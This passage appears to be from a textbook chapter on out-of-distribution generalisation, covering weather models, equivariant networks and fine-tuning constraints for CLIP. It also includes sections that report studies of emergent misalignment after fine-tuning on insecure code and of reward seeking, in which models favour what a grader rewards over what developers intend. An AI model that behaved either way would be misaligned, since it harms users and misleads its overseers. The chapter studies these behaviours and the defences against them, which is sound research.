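AI weather models face a similar problem. They learn from several decades of past weather, and most have few physical laws built in. In a 2025 paper, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet on data with all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed. It forecast ordinary weather about as accurately as it did when trained on the full data, but it could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there. This means it could apply what it had learned about strong storms in other basins, even though it could not work out how strong storms behave from weak ones alone.

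In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhang, Fischer, Zscheischler and Engelke tested three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on weather that broke local records. The main European physics-based model had smaller errors than the AI models for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models predicted too few records, and the further a temperature went beyond the old record, the more they underestimated how extreme it was. The physics-based model solves equations for the motion and heating of air, which still apply on a record-breaking day. The AI models date from 2022 and 2023, so newer ones may do better.

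### Symmetry built into the layers

A symmetry is a change to the input with a known effect on the right answer. If we rotate a molecule, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network $f$ is equivariant to rotation if

$$f(Rx)=R\,f(x)$$

for every rotation $R$ and every input $x$. If the output should stay the same, as with a molecule's energy, the network is invariant. One can build an invariant network by using only the distances between atoms as inputs, since rotation leaves those unchanged. Equivariant layers can also process directions, in such a way that they rotate along with the input. Convolutional networks are a familiar example for another symmetry, because shifting an image shifts their internal features by the same amount (apart from effects at the edges).

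Rotation is one of the few cases in which a constraint guarantees equal accuracy in a new domain. If $f^*$ gives the true forces, then

$$\lVert f(Rx)-f^*(Rx)\rVert=\lVert R\,f(x)-R\,f^*(x)\rVert=\lVert f(x)-f^*(x)\rVert .$$

A rotation-equivariant network has the same error in every orientation. If all the training molecules face north, it does just as well on the same molecules facing east, while an ordinary network might do much worse. But this guarantee doesn't extend to new chemical elements or to bonds longer than those in the training data.

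Equivariance can also greatly reduce the training data a network needs. Batzner and colleagues reported in 2022 that NequIP, an equivariant network for forces between atoms, outperformed earlier models while using up to 1,000 times less training data. The alternative is data augmentation, in which an ordinary network learns the symmetry from randomly rotated copies of the training examples. Augmentation works better for rotation than it would for fares or temperatures, because the copies can cover the full range of orientations, whereas fares have no upper limit.

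Researchers disagree about whether equivariance is still worthwhile with large datasets and powerful computers. Equivariant layers are often slower and harder to program, and some successful models do without them. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2024 to predict the structure of proteins and other molecules, dropped its predecessor's equivariant structure module and was trained on randomly rotated structures instead. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors*, from 2025, Kreiman and colleagues trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, directly on the coordinates of atoms. Its errors in energy and force were competitive with those of a leading equivariant network trained with the same amount of computation.

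Other studies favour equivariance even at scale. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer and colleagues compared equivariant networks with data augmentation on colliding rigid objects. With enough passes through the data, augmentation closed the gap in data efficiency, but the equivariant networks were still better at every computing budget tested. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry* (2025), Ngo and Ravanbakhsh studied forces between atoms and found that the error of equivariant networks fell faster as data, model size and computing increased, so their relative advantage grew with scale. For example, if one network's error is proportional to $C^{-0.30}$ and another's to $C^{-0.25}$, where $C$ is the amount of computing, a 1,000-fold increase in $C$ divides the first error by 7.9 and the second by 5.6.

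The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much data and computation each approach needs. An ordinary network can learn rotation well enough to compete, but it may need more of either to reach the same accuracy. The case for equivariance is much stronger for a developer with a few thousand computationally intensive quantum-chemistry calculations than for one with a hundred million.

### When a true law helps

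Building a true law into a network rules out some of the functions that fit the training data. This improves predictions in a new domain if the excluded functions include ones that would fail there. Equivariance rules out functions that fit the training orientations but fail on new ones. The cap on evaporation rules out functions that predict excessive drying. Mass conservation does not, because it doesn't determine how much water goes to the river and how much evaporates.

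The railway's choice model already obeys a conservation law, because the predicted shares of train passengers and drivers always add up to 100%. The small train-fare network satisfied this law at every fare and still predicted that 99% of travellers would take a £20 train. A monotonic architecture would have prevented that by restricting how the train's share responds to the fare.

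## Keeping a fine-tuned model close to its pretrained state

Most image and language tasks have no known law or symmetry to build into the network. For these tasks, developers usually start from a pretrained network, which has already been trained on a very large and varied dataset, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on examples of their own task. A pretrained network often works in many domains, but fine-tuning it on a few of them can make it worse in the others. Several constraints therefore limit how far fine-tuning changes the network. They can only preserve robustness that the pretrained network already has, and some of that robustness is an artefact of how researchers measure it.

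### Sketches in the training data

CLIP recognises objects in sketches and paintings much better than networks trained on ImageNet photographs. It turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and learns to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. To classify a picture without fine-tuning, it compares the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

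CLIP's training images come from the web, which includes many sketches and paintings, so a test on sketches may not be out-of-domain for CLIP. Removing near-copies of the test images from the training data does not solve this problem. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of one dataset cleaned this way still consisted of "renditions", the paper's term for drawings, paintings and similar images.

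To remove the whole domain, they labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort about 200 million more. They set the classifiers strictly enough that 98% of the validation images accepted as natural were natural. This left 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets in the same way, then trained CLIP from scratch on different collections of 57 million images.

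| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A network trained without renditions is less than half as accurate on them. The ambiguous images in the random sample can't explain the difference, because a network trained on the mixture in the second row, which has none, does just as well. The gap also remained as training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, with the network trained on natural images reaching only about 40% of the other network's accuracy on most rendition tests.

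CLIP does learn features from photographs that are useful for drawings. With hundreds of possible labels, 17.8% accuracy is far above chance, and networks trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. But adding a comparatively small number of drawings to the training data helps much more.

### Test images that pretraining covered poorly

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied how much accuracy after fine-tuning depends on how well pretraining covered the images. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of each image and its embedding of the correct label, which is 1 when the two point the same way. They did this for five of the DomainBed datasets. They discarded images that scored below 0.15, because many had wrong labels,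 and above 0.40, because the label often appeared as text in the picture. They counted the remaining images as well covered by pretraining if they scored above 0.21 and poorly covered if they scored below it. This score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning better than whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking image.

They then fine-tuned CLIP on all but one of the domains and tested it on the one left out. CLIPood, one of the strongest methods, averaged 84.7% on well-covered images and 57.1% on poorly covered ones. Part of that difference is because the poorly covered images are harder for any network. Small objects, for example, tend to have low scores. A network also trained on the target domain scored 91.0% and 75.8%, so CLIPood fell short by 6.3 points on well-covered images and 18.7 points on poorly covered ones.

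Much of the shortfall comes from one dataset, TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Without it, the average shortfall is 0.4 points on well-covered images and 7.6 on poorly covered ones. The split by coverage still matters for the other four datasets, but much less.

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features and fail to learn new ones that generalise. Their results support a weaker claim. Compared with CLIP before fine-tuning, CLIPood gained 9.0 points on poorly covered images and 5.7 on well-covered ones, so it did learn something useful about the images that CLIP had handled badly. (The comparison flatters it slightly, since the researchers picked out the poorly covered images by CLIP's own low scores, which left more room for improvement.)

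### How fine-tuning distorts features

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered CLIP's average accuracy on unseen domains from 71.5% to 65.5%, and most of the loss was on images that pretraining had covered well. The training settings may be partly responsible, because the researchers used those that each method's original developers recommended, and the ones for ordinary training may not suit CLIP.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared fine-tuning the whole network with training only a new last layer on top of frozen features. Across ten datasets, fine-tuning the whole network was on average 2 percentage points more accurate in-domain and 7 points less accurate out of domain.

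A small railway example shows how this happens. Suppose a pretrained network has learned a good feature, the total cost of a train trip, and a new last layer turns it into a utility:

$$V=v\,(b_1\cdot\text{fare}+b_2\cdot\text{parking}).$$

Pretraining has set $b_1=b_2=1$, and the new weight $v$ starts at 0. The true utility falls by 2 units for each extra €10 spent on the fare or station parking, so the correct solution is $v=-2$ with the feature unchanged. But parking was free on all the recorded trips.

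Fine-tuning the whole network changes $v$ and $b_1$ but not $b_2$, because parking is always zero in the data. With small training steps, $b_1^2-v^2$ stays at its starting value of 1, so the network fits the data at $v\approx-1.25$ and $b_1\approx1.60$. The effect of the fare is now exactly right, since $-1.25\times1.60=-2$. In a city where parking costs money, however, the network predicts that €10 of parking lowers utility by only 1.25, because the last layer adapted to the new $b_1$ while $b_2$ stayed the same.

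As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues proposed training the last layer first and then the whole network. In the example, the first stage reaches $v=-2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$. The error is then zero, so the second stage changes nothing, and the effect of parking is also correct. In their experiments, this method was about 10 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning out of domain and 1 point more accurate in-domain.

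The gain was much smaller in Teterwak and colleagues' tests, where training the last layer first raised the average from 65.5% to 66.3%. That is still well below CLIP without fine-tuning. The method protects the features only if the last layer alone can fit the data nearly perfectly. Otherwise a large error remains after the first stage, and the second stage changes the features to reduce it.

### Distances and averages

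A more direct constraint penalises the distance between the weights $\theta$ and their pretrained values $\theta_0$:

$$L(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2 .$$

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed this penalty in 2018 under the name L2-SP. It works like weight decay, except that it pulls the weights towards their pretrained values instead of towards zero. The hard version of the constraint freezes some of the weights. Attention tuning, for example, trains only a transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input.

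The distance between two networks' weights is an imperfect measure of how differently they behave. The network $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$ outputs $x$. If we swap its two hidden units, every weight changes sign, but the output is still $x$. In other networks, a small change to one important weight can alter many predictions. A penalty on features avoids the first problem by comparing the internal signals of the fine-tuned and pretrained networks instead of their weights. MIRO, one such method, keeps the intermediate features close to CLIP's.

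Another option is to fine-tune without a constraint and then average the old and new weights:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1 .$$

Wortsman and colleagues tested this on CLIP in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*. Averaging improved accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. Averaging can fail for unrelated networks. If we average the two versions of the small network above, every weight becomes zero, and so does the output. Averaging works after fine-tuning because the fine-tuned weights started from the pretrained ones and usually remain compatible with them. Related methods leave out the pretrained weights and average the weights from many steps of the fine-tuning run.

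The last kind of constraint compares outputs. For an input $x$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new probabilities $p_\theta$ and the old ones $p_0$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)} .$$

The divergence is zero if the pretrained and fine-tuned models give the same probabilities. If the pretrained model gives "dog" 70% and "wolf" 30%, and the fine-tuned one gives 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.12. Training adds $\lambda$ times the average divergence to the loss. CLIPood constrains the outputs in a related way, using a loss based on CLIP's original text embeddings, and also averages old and new weights.

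The table shows how these methods did in Teterwak and colleagues' comparison, averaged over the five datasets.

| Method | All images | Well covered | Poorly covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| Last layer first | 66.3% | 72.0% | 47.7% |
| Attention layers only | 72.7% | 78.4% | 51.8% |
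| Averaging weights during training (MPA) | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| Features kept close to CLIP's (MIRO) | 75.0% | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| MIRO and MPA together | 77.7% | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |

Four of these constraints, used alone or together, raised accuracy on unseen domains by 7 to 13 points over ordinary fine-tuning, whereas CORAL, which matches features between training domains, lowered it slightly. With a strong pretrained model, staying close to the pretrained state helped far more than finding what the few training domains have in common. Much of the gain came from avoiding the damage done by ordinary fine-tuning, since the improvement over CLIP before fine-tuning was only 1 to 7 points.

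Validation on the training domains again hurt performance. SWAD, a method much like MPA, uses the loss on those domains to decide which training steps to average. It scored 51.1% on poorly covered images, about 2 points below MPA. Teterwak and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting the training domains.

These figures all measure accuracy. Keeping a model close to its pretrained state also preserves its irregular responses. For example, a penalty that kept a fine-tuned TabPFN close to the original would tend to preserve its wrong responses to price, so the railway company would still need to constrain the direction of those responses.

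### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a language model's behavior far outside the domain of the fine-tuning data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues described an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

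Here the model is fine-tuned on programming requests, so everyday questions lie outside the fine-tuning domain. The fine-tuning loss is the same for a model that writes flawed code but is otherwise unchanged and for one that has become harmful in general, so inductive bias determines which of them training produces. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Soligo and colleagues suggesting that general misalignment is the easier solution, because it takes a smaller change in the weights and is more stable. If so, a penalty on how far the weights move could favour general misalignment over narrow misalignment.

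Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences that a company could apply while customers fine-tune its models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on four sets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. Another language model then graded Qwen's answers to 24 general questions from 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

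Two of the defences are penalties. One adds the KL divergence from the original model, with $\lambda=0.1$. The other, LDIFS, adds the squared distance between the two models' internal features at every fifth layer:

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\lVert \mathbf{x}_\theta-\mathbf{x}_{\theta_0}\rVert^2 .$$

Two more defences supply the bad trait during training, so that fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it. Preventive steering computes an "evil" direction, the average difference between the model's internal signals when it is told to be evil and when it is told to be helpful. It adds a multiple of this direction to the signals during fine-tuning but not afterwards. Inoculation prompting does the same with a written instruction, telling the model during training that it is an evil assistant.

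The remaining defence mixes harmless general examples into the fine-tuning data. Kaczér and colleagues tried random examples and also a selection of the most useful ones. To select them, they compared the loss $\bar L_{\text{mis}}$ of deliberately misaligned models on each example $d$ with the loss $L_{\text{al}}$ of an aligned model:

$$s_d=\frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}(d)-L_{\text{al}}(d)}{L_{\text{al}}(d)+\varepsilon},$$

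where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by a number close to zero. With losses of 2.4 and 1.2, the score is about 1. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give, so training on it works against misalignment. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the model less coherent on general questions, so the researchers filtered those out. They never used the dataset under test to build the misaligned models, which makes the test fairer.

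The table averages the results over the four datasets.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the fine-tuning domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Fine-tuning without a defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Feature penalty (LDIFS) | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
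| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| 5% random general examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| 5% selected general examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the misalignment on general questions, even though it compared the two models only on the fine-tuning data. In the travel experiments, slope penalties on cheap trips also improved responses on expensive ones. The feature penalty had almost no effect, so a constraint on internal signals can fail even when a constraint on outputs works. The figures come from single training runs, so the small differences among the best defences are unreliable.

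Incoherent answers never count as misaligned, so a defence could look successful just by making the model less coherent. This does not explain the success of the KL penalty or preventive steering, since both made answers more coherent. It is a bigger concern for random general examples, which reduced misaligned answers on the security dataset from 26.3% to 1.4% but increased incoherent ones from 19.4% to 26.1%.

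The last column shows how much the model learned of the behaviour in its fine-tuning data. Kaczér and colleagues use this measure to find out whether a defence prevents learning in general, though a provider may be happy if a model learns less of the harmful medical advice. The KL penalty and preventive steering both reduced this learning substantially, while mixed-in examples did not.

Later results suggest that the choice of examples matters. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing a model's reports about itself into the training data generally worked better than harmless instructions or inoculation prompting. Self-reports and inoculation reduced largely different kinds of misalignment, so the researchers also combined them. The comparison does not adjust for the amount of training data. At the highest setting, self-reports made up a third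 of the data, adding 50% more examples, whereas inoculation prompting adds none.

A further approach projects the weight updates onto a direction associated with safe behaviour. For an update $\Delta$ and a direction $u$, the projection is

$$\Delta'=\frac{u\cdot\Delta}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u .$$

If $\Delta=(3,4)$ and $u=(1,0)$, only $(3,0)$ remains. This removes anything the model learned about its task in the second direction, whether or not it was harmful. Hsu and colleagues proposed a version of this method in 2024. They apply it after fine-tuning, so Kaczér and colleagues' comparison of defences during training does not cover it.

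### When staying close prevents learning

A KL penalty does not distinguish harmful changes from other changes. To test how this affects learning, Kaczér and colleagues devised an algebra task in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swap meanings. With the usual meanings, the model trained with a KL penalty got 48.2% of the answers right, compared with 37.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. On the three levels with swapped meanings, ordinary fine-tuning scored 30.0%, 34.3% and 37.7%, while training with the KL penalty scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training.

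The formula shows why such tasks are difficult. Suppose the training data always give the same next word, and training minimises the ordinary loss plus 0.1 times the KL divergence. If the original model gave that word a probability of 50%, the probability at the minimum is above 99.99%. If the original probability was one in a million, it is only about 69%, and an answer with five such words in a row would have a probability of about 15%. That is still too high to explain scores of zero, so the penalty probably also kept training from reaching the minimum.

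The KL penalty does not always hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the original model scored 0%, ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the penalty reached 44.6%. The task requires new knowledge, but the model doesn't have to contradict what it has learned about arithmetic symbols. Kaczér and colleagues do not establish how often real tasks resemble the algebra test.

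Preventive steering did no harm on the algebra and Faroese tasks, but it failed when the researchers trained a smaller model on school mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. With steering, accuracy stayed at 66% at a low strength and fell to 38% at a higher one, probably because the model has to produce its own training answers and produces bad ones when steered toward the evil direction. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 3 points lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning, which is within the range of chance for a test of 100 problems. Mixing in general examples did no harm.

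The protection from a KL penalty can also be short-lived. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found that misalignment spread again after very little further training without the penalty. A provider would therefore have to apply the penalty in every later round of fine-tuning, even on data that seems harmless.

### Varied training and reward seeking

Mixing general examples into fine-tuning works partly because it brings more situations inside the training distribution. Training on as wide a variety of tasks as possible would extend this approach, but in reinforcement learning it may also encourage reward seeking, in which a model aims for whatever its grader scores highly, even where that differs from the task its developers intended. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) proposes a way to measure which training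 pressures make a trait more common. Its framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward seeking.

Suppose that training has 1,000 steps, and that each step in an environment multiplies the odds of every strategy that succeeds there by 1.02. The odds of a trick that works in only one environment rise at all 1,000 steps if training uses only that environment, but at only 100 if training is spread evenly over ten. Reward seeking works in every environment, so its odds rise at all 1,000 steps in both cases. If reward seeking starts out a million times less common than the trick, it stays a million times less common after training in one environment, but ends up about 55 times as common as the trick after training in ten. The same arithmetic favours any general strategy, including an honest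 effort to do each task well, so the variety of environments alone does not determine which general strategy becomes most common.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed mathematical model. Reward-seeking reasoning that starts out rarer can still become dominant if there is enough extra variety. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

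Experiments have so far tested a related question, whether more reinforcement learning makes reward seeking more common. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it did in OpenAI's o3. They taught versions from different stages of one training run that the grader rewarded one thing while users or developers wanted another, and later versions were more inclined to favor what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The result may depend on the model or on how it was trained. A direct test of the prediction would vary the number of environments while holding the amount of computing fixed, and neither experiment did this.

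A KL penalty towards the original model would discourage reward seeking if the original model rarely reasoned that way, but it would just as strongly discourage a better way of doing the task that was also rare.
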